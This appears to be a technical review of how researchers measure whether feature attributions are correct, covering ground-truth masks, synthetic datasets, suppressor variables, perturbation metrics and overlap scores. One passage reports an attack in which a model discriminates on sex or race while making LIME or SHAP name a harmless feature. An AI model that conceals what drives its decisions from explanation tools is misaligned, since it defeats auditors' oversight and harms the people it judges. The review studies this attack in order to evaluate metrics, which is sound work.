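# Measuring the correctness of feature attributions: overlap with a known ground truth, and why perturbation-based scores are hard to control in experiments

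## What it means for an explanation to be correct

Deep neural networks and similar models compute their outputs from millions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell from those parameters why a given input led to a given output. Explainable AI develops methods to answer that question. One of the most common kinds of explanation it produces is the feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. These parts, or features, may be the pixels of a picture, the words of a text or the time points of a measurement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) considers a model f that maps an input x with d features to a number f(x), usually its score for one class, and defines an attribution as a list of d numbers that divides the credit for f(x) among the features. A heatmap displays the attribution as colour over the input.

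*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a correct explanation. Each input is a curve of 200 time points. The curve is a random walk, a line that wanders up and down by chance, with a peak or a valley added to one stretch of 30 points. A classifier labels the curve A for a peak and B for a valley. The attribution gives each time point a score, and a fully correct heatmap of these scores is bright over the 30 points with the added shape and dim elsewhere. The heatmap shows where the shape is, but the reader still has to look at the curve to see whether it is a peak or a valley. Without the heatmap, a reader can hardly tell which bump decided the label, because the random walk produces bumps of similar size. Baer and colleagues knew where the heatmap should be bright because they simulated the classifier as well as the curves. With a trained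 model, researchers normally don't know this.

Correctness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls this faithfulness and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) describes correctness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth". If a model relies on thirty points in an input and a heatmap marks only ten of them, the heatmap is correct but incomplete.

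### Three questions about one heatmap

Someone who calls a heatmap correct may mean that it marks what the model used, what distinguishes the classes in the data, or what a person would point to. People often confuse these meanings. In the simulated curves, the model used the same 30 points that distinguish the classes. But the meanings can also differ widely, as with a picture classifier that relied on a watermark.

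Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older way of turning a picture into numbers. Both recognised horses with high accuracy. They made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output back through its layers and divides it among the pixels. The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector model's highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures and had gone unnoticed. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto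 a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's label changed from car to horse.

For a horse picture with the tag on it, a correct heatmap of the Fisher vector model marks the tag, because the model used it. An account of what distinguishes the classes in the data would have to include both the tag and the horse, since both are correlated with the label. A person would point to the horse, so a heatmap that highlights the horse would be plausible, but it would be wrong for the Fisher vector model and right for the neural network. The correct heatmap also changes from picture to picture, since most of the horse pictures had no tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the Fisher vector model's heatmaps, they found clusters on the horse and rider and on wooden hurdles as well as on the tag.

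This case only partly separates the model from the data, because the tag was informative as well as used. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give a clearer example in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They then explained the model with two versions of Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. The interventional version breaks the statistical dependence between features, so body mass index gets no credit because the model doesn't use it. The observational version keeps that dependence, so body mass index gets some credit because it correlates with features the model does use.

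A model can also rely on a feature that carries no information about the class on its own. Such a feature, called a suppressor, helps by removing noise from another feature that is informative. In the smallest example from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), a measurement X₁ equals the target Y minus a nuisance X₂ that is independent of Y. The best model predicts Y perfectly by adding X₁ and X₂, so it gives them equal weight even though X₂ alone is useless for predicting Y. Age could be a suppressor if blood pressure predicts a disease and age only shifts the normal level of blood pressure.

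The answer a user needs depends on their purpose. Chen and colleagues consider a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what the bank's model used. When they set applicants' features to the average, starting with the highest-ranked, the predicted risk of default fell much further under the interventional ranking than under the observational one. A biologist looking for the genes that cause a drug response needs an explanation of the data rather than the model. In a test where 40 of 1,000 genes were causal, the observational ranking recovered more of the causal genes.

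Haufe and colleagues hold the stricter view that a non-zero score should imply a statistical association with the target. They say that attributions without this property are unreliable for diagnosing models, suggesting scientific hypotheses or choosing interventions. This requirement is reasonable for those uses, but it concerns the data. From here on, correctness concerns the model, so a heatmap that marks a suppressor is correct if the model relies on that suppressor.

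Attribution methods can highlight a watermark even when it was uninformative or absent during training. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions, with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. Networks from the 80/20 condition used the watermark, since their AUROC, the probability that a random dog picture gets a higher dog score than a random cat picture, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test pictures where the watermark no longer tracked the class. Yet five attribution methods, including two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance under all three conditions. The presence of the watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this relative importance, while whether the watermark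 had been informative or uninformative during training explained only 2% to 3%.

Some of that highlighting may still accurately reflect how the models work. A network can use an uninformative watermark as a suppressor, subtracting it from the animal underneath. Networks trained without watermarks also did slightly worse when half the test pictures had one (0.87 against 0.90), so the watermark probably had some effect on their output. But Clark and colleagues also inverted the colour encoding, so that dark pixels got the high numbers, and retrained the networks. Accuracy stayed about the same, but for three of the five methods the watermark now mostly lowered the importance of its area. That is hard to explain if the scores track what the networks learned. The bright corner of the heatmap was therefore a good reason to investigate the Fisher vector model but weak evidence against it, and the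 case against the model rests on the cutting and pasting of the tag.

### Why there is usually no answer key

A heatmap cannot be scored against a true explanation the way a prediction is scored against a true label, because people cannot label the pixels that a network used to recognize, say, a horse. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone able to judge whether an interpretation is faithful would already understand the model and need no interpretation. People can annotate what they themselves find relevant, but comparing a heatmap with those annotations measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Toy datasets with known relevant features do not fully solve the problem. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) points out that a model may not decide in the way the labels assume, and that only perfect knowledge of the model would yield true labels.

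Looking at a heatmap is not enough to tell whether the explanation is correct. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) illustrates that a strange heatmap can be a faithful explanation of a model that relies on something strange, or a faulty explanation of a sound model. A sensible-looking heatmap can also mislead, because a faulty explanation can hide a fault in the model.

How well people perform with explanations doesn't show whether the explanations are correct either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would find the punctuation unconvincing, distrust the model when it was wrong and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected how the model worked.

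The lack of a known correct explanation also makes it hard to evaluate the metrics themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) rates a metric by how often it favours the more faithful of two explanations. This leads to what the study calls a paradox, because nobody can guarantee which explanation is more faithful while people still disagree about how to measure faithfulness. The study therefore uses pairs in which one explanation is probably more faithful than the other.

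Correctness is hard to define partly because "what the model used" can mean different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that every additive attribution method rests on choices, such as which reference input to compare against or what it means for a feature to be absent. Two methods that make different choices can disagree about a prediction without either containing an error. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes a similar argument about faithfulness metrics. It reconstructs eight of them and argues that "faithfulness" refers to a common relation between model and explanation but leaves part of that relation unspecified. Some of the eight require the attribution scores to predict or track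 how much the output changes when features change, while others require only that disturbing the marked features changes the output.

Jacovi and Goldberg add that no explanation can be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs, instead of whether it is faithful.

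### Two families of measurement

Localisation metrics require the researcher to know which features determine the output, so they usually rely on synthetic data such as the curves above. The researcher makes a ground-truth mask, with 1 for each feature that matters and 0 for the rest, and scores how well the attribution overlaps it. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications and found some form of comparison with ground-truth datasets in 119 of them, more than for any other kind of metric. According to DFKI, the German research centre that hosts the review's online catalogue, a mask tests correctness if it comes from the process that generated the data, and plausibility if it comes from human annotators. Testing correctness this way still requires the assumption that a model with accurate predictions relies on the intended features, and the two horse classifiers were both accurate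 but relied on different things. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) therefore objects to using the same fixed answer for every model on a given input.

Perturbation-based metrics do not need a mask. The researcher alters or removes features in order of their scores, reruns the model and records how the output changes. If the attribution is correct, removing the highest-scored features should change the output a lot, and removing the lowest-scored ones should change it very little. Cutting the tag out of the horse pictures was an informal test of this kind. The approach suits real data and tests the model being explained, which a fixed mask may not do. However, it assumes that the output for an altered input is still informative about the original input. A curve with a stretch set to zero may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and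 the output may change for that reason alone. Baer and colleagues stress that neither mask-based nor perturbation-based metrics measure correctness directly, and that the two can disagree about the same explanation.

Correctness is also called faithfulness or fidelity, and Jacovi and Goldberg list accountability and descriptive accuracy among the other terms in use. Nauta and colleagues use "coherence" for plausibility. Papers also draw the categories differently. Nauta and colleagues count both synthetic-data checks and deletion tests as measures of correctness, whereas *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* lists faithfulness and localisation as separate properties. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) counts the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scored point falls inside a marked region, as a measure of plausibility. Some of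 this disagreement disappears once we ask who or what produced the mask. In what follows, correctness and plausibility are properties of an explanation, and localisation and perturbation are ways of measuring.

### Estimating correctness and setting it

Most researchers use these metrics to estimate correctness. They have an attribution method that produces heatmaps for a trained model, and they want to score it, often to rank it against other methods. The metric has to work with their model and data, which rarely come with a trustworthy ground-truth mask, and it has to put explanations in the right order. An error that shifts every method's score by the same amount does not change the ranking.

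To set correctness rather than measure it, a researcher first chooses a level and then makes an explanation that has it. Baer and colleagues needed to do this for a user study on whether more correct explanations help people understand a classifier. Existing methods would have been poorly suited to the study because their heatmaps differ in sparsity, complexity and general appearance as well as correctness, and any of these differences could affect the reader.

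This task requires a score with a fixed meaning and a way to build a heatmap with a chosen score. Overlap with a mask provides both. To make a heatmap that covers 70% of a 30-point region, a researcher shifts the highlighted stretch sideways by nine points and changes nothing else. A perturbation score is computed by running a model on altered inputs, so it depends on that model and on settings such as the replacement value, which the researcher substitutes for a removed feature. Researchers can score an existing heatmap this way, but they have little guidance on how to build one with a chosen score. Baer and colleagues rejected perturbation-based metrics for their experiment because these metrics lack a ground truth and are sensitive to such settings.

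## Building a test case in which the correct explanation is known

Overlap between a heatmap and a ground-truth mask measures correctness only if the mask marks the features that the model uses. Researchers make such masks in several ways, some of which guarantee this more strongly than others. Outlining the object in a photograph gives the weakest guarantee, because it assumes that the model uses the object. Writing the decision rule by hand gives the strongest, because the researcher knows exactly which features determine the decision, but there is then no trained network to explain.

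### Photographs and mosaics

The simplest mask is a box or outline that a person draws around the object in a photograph. It keeps the test realistic, since researchers can use the pictures and models they care about. But the mask shows what the model uses only if the model relies on the object itself, and Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) point out in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* that nobody can ensure this with real photographs. Image classifiers have missed cows standing on a beach and have reported a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. The Fisher vector model relied on a source tag, so a box around the horse would have been the wrong mask.

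Photographers also tend to put the object in the middle, so an attribution that always marks the centre of the picture scores well whatever the model does. Asking experts to draw the masks does not solve the problem. Haufe and colleagues note that a model can exploit a pattern that experts do not yet know about. An expert might then reject a correct heatmap.

Mosaics require a weaker assumption. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, follow a design by Arias-Duart and colleagues and arrange four photographs at random in a two-by-two grid. Two come from a target class and two from other classes. The attribution method explains the model's score for the target class, and the mask is the two target cells. The Focus metric is the share of positive attribution inside those cells.

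This mask describes the model only if the model can tell the classes apart and its evidence for a class lies mainly in pictures of that class. The evidence does not have to be the object itself. In a mosaic with tagged horse pictures, the source tag would lie inside a horse cell, so a heatmap of the Fisher vector model that marked the tag would score well, as it should. A heatmap that wrongly marked the horse would score equally well, because the mask covers the whole cell.

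The assumption is less safe when the classes look alike. One of the mosaics from Fresz and colleagues combines Bernese mountain dogs with Greater Swiss mountain dogs, so a patch of fur in the wrong cell could be real evidence for the target class. A mosaic of four photographs may also be out-of-distribution for a model trained on single photographs, even if each picture in it is in-distribution.

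The grid pointing game is a similar test in which each class appears at most once. According to Fresz and colleagues, Rao and colleagues made such a test stricter by giving each cell a separate output head, or final classification stage. Information from the other cells then cannot reach the head that produces the explained score, so any attribution outside the correct cell is an error. This design establishes which cell the network uses, but not what it uses within that cell, and it requires a network built unlike an ordinary classifier.

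### Rendered scenes

Computer graphics give the researcher control over everything in the picture. Arras and colleagues built their dataset, CLEVR-XAI, with the generator behind CLEVR, a collection of rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders on a grey surface that a network has to answer questions about. The 10,000 scenes in CLEVR-XAI each contain 3 to 10 objects that vary in shape, size, colour and material. Arras and colleagues rendered every scene a second time, with the lights off and a unique colour for each object, to find out which pixels belong to which object. Each question comes with a small program that computes the answer from the list of objects, and this program identifies the objects that matter. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the mask covers only that sphere.

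The correct object depends on the question, so one picture can have several masks, and a heatmap that marks every object scores low. The grey surface is the same in every scene, so a network cannot infer the answer from it. The objects stand at random positions, often close together or partly hidden, which makes it harder for a network to recognise a shape from the empty space around it.

The questions include 39,761 that concern a single object. The other 100,000 can involve counting, comparison or spatial relations, and for these Arras and colleagues found no unique way to define the mask. For example, one question refers to the other objects of the same size as a shiny sphere. The narrowest mask contains only the sphere. A wider one adds the three other small objects, the next adds a large shiny cylinder that the program considers while searching for the sphere, and the widest contains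 every object in the scene. A network might use the objects in any of these masks, or solve the question in some other way, so a researcher who knows everything about the scene still has to guess how the network reaches its answer.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) measures what the network uses instead of inferring it from the task. The researchers render cartoon birds with five kinds of part: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Each part comes in 3 to 9 variants, which allows 2,592 combinations, and 50 randomly chosen combinations serve as species. To measure how important the beak is in a picture, the researchers render the same bird without a beak, run the network on both versions and record how far the score for the correct species falls.

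Removing a part this way exposes the scenery behind it instead of leaving a grey patch that could distort the network's output. The training set also contains birds with missing parts, and the network learns to treat every species that fits the remaining parts as a valid answer. Incomplete birds are therefore not out-of-distribution. As a further check, Hesse and colleagues remove background objects one at a time and count an object as unimportant if the score falls by less than 5%.

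Unlike a drawn mask, these importance scores change when the network changes. But they come from deleting one part at a time, which assumes that the network processes each part separately. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this need not be true. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify a species, deleting either one may leave the network's output unchanged, and both then appear unimportant even though the network uses both. Training on incomplete birds may also teach the network to rely on more parts than it otherwise would. Since the scores come from altering the input and measuring the change in output, FunnyBirds is itself a perturbation test under ideal conditions. Agreement between its ground truth and an ordinary perturbation metric is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated measurements.

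Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extend the idea to time series and tables. They turn each bird into a silhouette and record the distance from its centre to each point of the outline, which gives a curve of up to 1,251 points. To measure the importance of a wing, they remove it from the bird and trace the outline again. Their time series classifier performed poorly, with an F1 score of 0.63 (F1 combines precision and recall). This does not invalidate importance scores measured on the classifier itself, though it would make a mask derived from the task nearly useless.

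For tabular data, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lower one feature by one of 100 steps and record the change in output. The plain gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each feature, reached a similarity of 0.98 with this ground truth, where 1 is perfect. The next best method reached 0.78, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, reached 0.56. The gradient's high score is unsurprising, because the effect of a small step is almost the same thing as a gradient. A measured ground truth therefore depends on how the features are changed as well as on the model, and a different method might have come first if the researchers had set each feature to its average instead.

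### A feature added to background noise

With time series, a researcher can add the feature that determines the class to a background and record its position. The software package *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) builds each series as x = n + f. The background n spans the whole series and can be random noise, a random walk or a seasonal pattern. The feature f is zero outside a chosen window, which the package stores as the mask. In one example, each series has 100 time points of noise. Series in one class contain a single pulse over 30 of the points, and series in the other contain a burst of oscillation. The window is placed at random in each series, so its position does not reveal the class.

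Baer also states the assumption under which this mask shows what a trained model uses. If the added feature is the only difference between the classes, a highly accurate model probably relies on it. The assumption fails if the generator introduces other differences, such as different overall statistics.

Routine preprocessing can introduce such a difference. Many researchers standardise each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A pulse raises the mean of its series, so subtracting the mean lowers the other 70 points. An oscillation with complete cycles does not change the mean. After standardisation, the background of the pulse class is slightly lower than that of the oscillation class, and a model could use this difference even though the mask marks only the window.

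The same approach works for text. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) adds or replaces words so that the new words correlate with the label, then counts how many of them an attribution ranks near the top. The surrounding text stays natural, which makes the test somewhat more realistic, but it may contain clues of its own unless the researcher breaks their link with the label. A purely synthetic series avoids this problem but looks less like real data, where the relevant information may lie in the relation between distant points or extend over the whole recording.

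### Models with a known rule

If a model is simple enough to read, the researcher can take the ground truth from the model instead of the task. In the linear model y = 0.7·x₁ + 0.3·x₂, both features affect the output, and the coefficients show how strongly it responds to each. A feature's contribution also depends on its value. If x₂ is zero, its term adds nothing to the output, however large the coefficient is. The coefficients are therefore not the correct explanation for every input, although some benchmarks use them that way.

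Rule-based classifiers also let us read the correct explanation directly from the model, and Guidotti used them as ground truth in 2021. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe the main limitation, which is that a set of rules has no learned internal layers, so it can only test attribution methods that work from inputs and outputs. It cannot test methods that pass signals back through a network, such as layer-wise relevance propagation.

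The rule a model follows can differ from the rule that produced its labels. Moustafa (2025), in *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, generates tables whose labels come from combinations of 12 known rules and stores which features determined the label for each row. Moustafa trained a model on each of 4,082 such datasets and chose 11 that range evenly in difficulty, from the worst model performance to the best. In the datasets where the model performs worst, it has not learned the rule, so the stored features need not be the ones it uses, and a correct explanation of the model could score badly. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) illustrates this mismatch with a model whose decision boundary disagrees with the importance scores taken from the data.

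A simulated classifier, like the one Baer and colleagues used for their curves with peaks and valleys, removes the mismatch because it applies the rule directly. The mask is therefore correct by definition. Such a classifier is useful for studying how people read heatmaps or how a scoring formula behaves, but it provides no evidence about whether an attribution method can explain a trained network.

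### Accuracy does not prove that the model uses the feature

Researchers usually want to explain trained models, and most test cases for these models rely on inferring from high accuracy that the model uses the intended feature. *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth* (2019) criticizes this inference for assuming that a network cannot learn from irrelevant objects. The two horse classifiers show why that assumption is unsafe. Researchers strengthen the inference in three main ways.

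One check is to remove the intended feature and test the model again. If the model relied on nothing else, its accuracy should fall to chance. This is easy for series of the form x = n + f, because the researcher has the feature and the background separately. Removing the pulse before standardising the series also removes the difference in level that the pulse caused, so the test misses the shortcut. Subtracting the pulse from the already standardised series leaves the shortcut in place, so a model that uses it can still score above chance. The researcher can also train a new model on the backgrounds alone. If it beats chance, the data contain a shortcut, whether or not the original model used it. If accuracy is at chance in both tests, the original model needs something in the window, but the tests don't show which points it needs or whether it also uses the background to interpret them.

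Another way is to vary competing cues at random. Arras and colleagues vary the positions and attributes of the objects, Hesse and colleagues vary the lighting, viewpoint and background, and Baer's package can vary the position of the window. A randomised cue no longer predicts the class, so a model gains nothing by using it as a substitute for the feature. This only works for cues the researcher thought of. In the standardised series, for example, randomising the position of the window does not remove the difference in level.

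The third way is to constrain the model by design, either by giving it separate heads for the cells of a mosaic or by writing its rule by hand. This removes doubt about what the model can use, to the extent that the design determines it. However, an attribution method that succeeds on a specially built model may not succeed on an ordinary one.

Agreement with an attribution method is weak evidence that a ground truth is correct. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) assigns an importance to every pixel of synthetic images and supports these values by showing that LIME produces similar ones under controlled conditions. This is reassuring if LIME is known to be correct in those conditions, but the dataset is meant to test methods like LIME, so the argument is close to circular.

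### An alternative without a mask

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues object that even a mask that fits one model may not fit another. They propose three requirements for a measure of explanation quality: its scores should respond to differences between inputs, respond to differences between models, and not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. Using a linear model's coefficients for every row violates the first requirement, and using a fixed mask for each input violates the second.

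They add that common ways of comparing an explanation with the coefficients are too coarse to detect large changes in the model. If a score depends only on the order and sign of the features, the coefficients (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.98) give the same result, although the second feature is almost irrelevant in one model and nearly as important as the first in the other. Perturbation metrics depend on both the input and the model, but they fail the third requirement because they evaluate the model on artificial inputs.

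Their alternative, AXE, needs no mask or altered inputs. It measures how well the highest-ranked features predict the model's output. For each input, it takes the top n features from the explanation and ignores all other columns. It then finds the k inputs most similar in those features and predicts the model's output from its outputs for these neighbours. The score is the share of inputs for which this prediction is right.

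Rawal and colleagues illustrate the method with two features and four clusters of points, centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model outputs 1 if x₁ is positive and ignores x₂. For a point near (2, 2), if an explanation ranks x₁ first, nearly all the resulting neighbours have output 1, and the score is close to 1. If it ranks x₂ first, the neighbours come from both sides of the boundary at x₁ = 0, and the score is about 0.5. A perturbation metric that adds noise to the top feature gives both explanations a score of zero unless the noise is large enough to move the point across the boundary. Noise that large also puts many of the altered points outside the clusters.

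The main test on real data used explanations that hide discrimination. Rawal and colleagues reproduced an attack on three datasets about credit and crime. In this attack, a model bases its decisions on a protected attribute such as sex or race but causes LIME or SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) to report a harmless feature instead. They then used each metric to compare explanations that named the protected attribute with explanations that named the harmless feature. AXE scored the correct explanations higher in all 10 set-ups, at 0.96 to 1.00 against 0.68 to 0.77. A metric that perturbs the top feature failed in 3 of the 10, and one that perturbs the remaining features failed in 7. In a second comparison on four datasets, these two perturbation metrics also ranked random attributions surprisingly high.

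The test with the discriminating models is strong evidence against relying on perturbation metrics when someone has designed the model to make those metrics misleading. The test also depends on a known ground truth, because Rawal and colleagues could identify the correct explanations only by knowing which attribute the models used. AXE can score explanations without a mask, but the evidence for trusting it still comes from models with a known rule.

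AXE also gives high scores to explanations that pick features predictive of the model's output, whether or not the model uses them. An explanation that wrongly credited body mass index in the mortality model from Chen and colleagues could therefore score well. The method has only been tested on tabular data, and it would be difficult to apply to time series in which the position of the informative window varies. Time points 40 to 69 may contain the pulse in one series and only noise in most of the others, so neighbours chosen by their values at those points would often have little relation to the pulse.

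### Features that are useful only in combination

When the data contain suppressors, researchers can also disagree about the mask even if they know the model exactly. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) and *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) both use a variant of the example from Haufe and colleagues, with x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. Here s is the signal that determines the class, and d is noise. In the 2023 paper, s is either 1 or −1.

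Suppose that x₁ is 0.4. The signal could be 1 with noise of −0.6, or −1 with noise of 1.4, and x₂ shows which case holds. The model x₁ − x₂ is always right because x₁ − x₂ = (s + d) − d = s.

Measuring correctness requires a mask based on the model. This mask marks both inputs, because the model computes its output from both. A mask based on association with the class would mark only x₁, and a heatmap that gives the two inputs equal credit would be scored as having half of its credit in the wrong place.

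A feature's association with the class is a poor guide to whether a model needs it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes that combinations of variables can contain information that no single variable has. Suppose the class depends on whether two coins show the same side. Neither coin alone helps predict the class, so a mask based on individual association would be empty, although any accurate model has to use both coins. Neither coin is merely removing noise from the other.

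The example with x₁ − x₂ cancels the noise perfectly, but suppressors do not depend on that. Wilming and colleagues also analyse two measurements whose noise is only partly correlated. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of the noise in x₁ and x₂, and c the correlation between them. The best linear classifier then has the weights

w₁ = α and w₂ = −α·c·s₁/s₂, with α = 1/√(1 + (c·s₁/s₂)²).

If c is zero, x₂ gets no weight. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71, so x₂ gets slightly more weight in absolute value than x₁, even though only x₁ contains information about the class.

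A perturbation test also assigns importance to x₂. As a simple version of deleting a feature, Wilming and colleagues set its weight to zero and calculate how much the squared error grows. For x₂ the increase is α²c²s₁², which is positive whenever the noise is correlated. With the numbers above, it is about 0.25, compared with 1.02 for x₁. This is the right result for measuring correctness, because the classifier does get worse without x₂. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that many common attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, also assign importance to suppressors.

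Haufe and colleagues question whether "using a feature" has a clear meaning here. Changing the noise at its source changes both measurements together, so the output x₁ − x₂ stays the same. Overwriting x₂ in the input while leaving x₁ alone, as perturbation metrics do, changes the output. A model can therefore depend on x₂ as an input without its predictions varying with the quantity that x₂ measures. If x₂ were a protected attribute, for instance, the model might be using it to remove that attribute's influence on x₁.

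Suppressors also matter for series with an added feature. A random walk changes little between neighbouring time points, so a point just outside the window shows roughly how high the background is inside it. A model can subtract that level to see the added shape more clearly. The outside point is then a suppressor, like x₂, and a mask that covers only the window is too narrow for this model. Training a new model on the backgrounds alone would not reveal the problem, because the background helps only in combination with the window. Randomising a cue so that it is independent of the class does not stop it from being a suppressor either, since it can still help to remove noise. Haufe and colleagues mention lighting and weather as possible suppressors in pictures.

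The researcher can avoid this by choosing a background in which the noise at each time point is independent of the noise at every other. Points outside the window then carry no information about the noise inside it. But noise in real recordings is rarely independent, so the safer mask makes the test less realistic. Measuring importance on the model, as in FunnyBirds, keeps the realistic background and can detect a suppressor, though the result again depends on the intervention. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* says it is hard to estimate how often suppressors distort explanations in practice, and recommends simulations that resemble the data of the field in question.

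### Models that use only part of the feature

A model can also rely on the intended feature without using all of it. For example, a series of independent noise might contain 30 consecutive points that shift up in one class and down in the other, always at the same place. The mask marks all 30 points. This mask is correct for a model that averages them. Another model might use only the edges of the shift, comparing the first shifted point with the point before it and the last shifted point with the point after it.

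The edge model uses four points, two inside the mask and two outside. Its correct heatmap therefore covers only 2 of the 30 points in the mask. A score based on the mask would be poor for this heatmap and perfect for one that wrongly marked the whole window.

The two models have almost the same accuracy. If the shift is three times the standard deviation of the noise, adding the two edge differences gives the right class 99.9% of the time, and averaging all 30 points is almost never wrong. More noise would widen the gap, because averaging more points cancels more noise and the edge model uses only a few. But a model that used 10 of the 30 points would still be hard to tell by accuracy from one that used them all.

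A more direct check is to replace the abrupt shift with one that rises and falls gradually. The averaging model still gives the right class, while the edge model loses most of its signal. But the gradual shift may be out-of-distribution, so a change in the output could have causes other than the loss of the edges. Adding gradual shifts to the training data would solve this problem, but it would also discourage the model from relying on the edges, so the researcher would be testing a different model.

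Changing the score helps with part of the problem. Arras and colleagues chose overlap scores that are high when most of the attribution lies inside the mask, even if it doesn't fill the whole object. These scores are fairer to a model that uses a few points in the middle of the window, but they still penalise the edge model for the two points outside.

Hesse and colleagues accept more than one correct explanation, because a network may not use every part of a bird. Only 50 of the 2,592 possible birds exist as species, so a network can often identify a bird from some of its parts. They work out which sets of parts are sufficient to identify each species and compare the explanation with the set it matches best, leaving out pictures that the network misclassifies. The score therefore doesn't penalize an explanation for omitting a part that the network did not need. But an explanation can also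 get a full score for naming a sufficient set that the network did not use, and only an intervention on the network itself can show whether it used that set.

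## Scoring how well a heatmap overlaps the known region

Even with a trustworthy ground-truth mask, a researcher needs a formula to score how well a heatmap overlaps it. Several formulas are in common use, and they can rank the same two heatmaps differently. Below, an input has N features with attribution scores a₁ to a_N, and the mask G contains K of these features. All scores are zero or positive until the discussion of negative scores.

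### Five ways to compute the overlap

The pointing game uses only the highest score. A heatmap scores a hit if its highest-scored feature lies in G, and a miss otherwise. Over many inputs, an attribution method gets

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses).

The score depends only on the heatmap's brightest point, so a method gets full marks if that point is on the right object, even if the rest of the attribution is scattered over the background. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a stricter version that takes the brightest area holding p% of the total attribution, counts a hit if this area lies inside the annotated box, and repeats the test for different values of p.

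Relevance mass accuracy, as Arras and colleagues call it, is the share of the attribution that falls inside the mask:

mass accuracy = (sum of aᵢ over G) / (sum of all aᵢ).

Mass accuracy is also called the "energy-based pointing game" and, as Akhtar (2023) notes in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*, "attribution localisation". It does not depend on how the attribution is spread within the mask. A heatmap with all its attribution on a single feature of G scores 1, so mass accuracy measures whether the attribution falls inside G but not whether it covers all of G.

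Relevance rank accuracy takes the K highest-scored features and counts how many of them are in the mask:

rank accuracy = |top K ∩ G| / K.

Rank accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so one extreme value outside the mask lowers it no more than a moderately high one. Arras and colleagues say this is why rank accuracy varied less between questions than mass accuracy in their experiments. A heatmap scores 1 only if it ranks every feature in the mask above every feature outside it, so rank accuracy also measures completeness.

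Intersection over union, or IoU, comes from object detection. The researcher picks a threshold t, and S is the set of features that score above it. Then

IoU = |S ∩ G| / |S ∪ G|.

Missing features and extra features both lower IoU, but differences between attribution scores on the same side of the threshold don't affect it. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) points out that such overlap scores rest on the assumption that an ideal heatmap covers the whole object, although a classifier may need only the face and not the body. This problem, where the model uses only part of the feature, affects IoU more than mass accuracy.

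The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUC-PR, avoids choosing one threshold by using all of them. The threshold falls step by step from the highest score to the lowest. At step j, the precision Pⱼ is the share of selected features that are in the mask, and the recall Rⱼ is the share of the mask that has been selected. The area is

AUC-PR = Σⱼ (Rⱼ − Rⱼ₋₁) · Pⱼ, with R₀ = 0.

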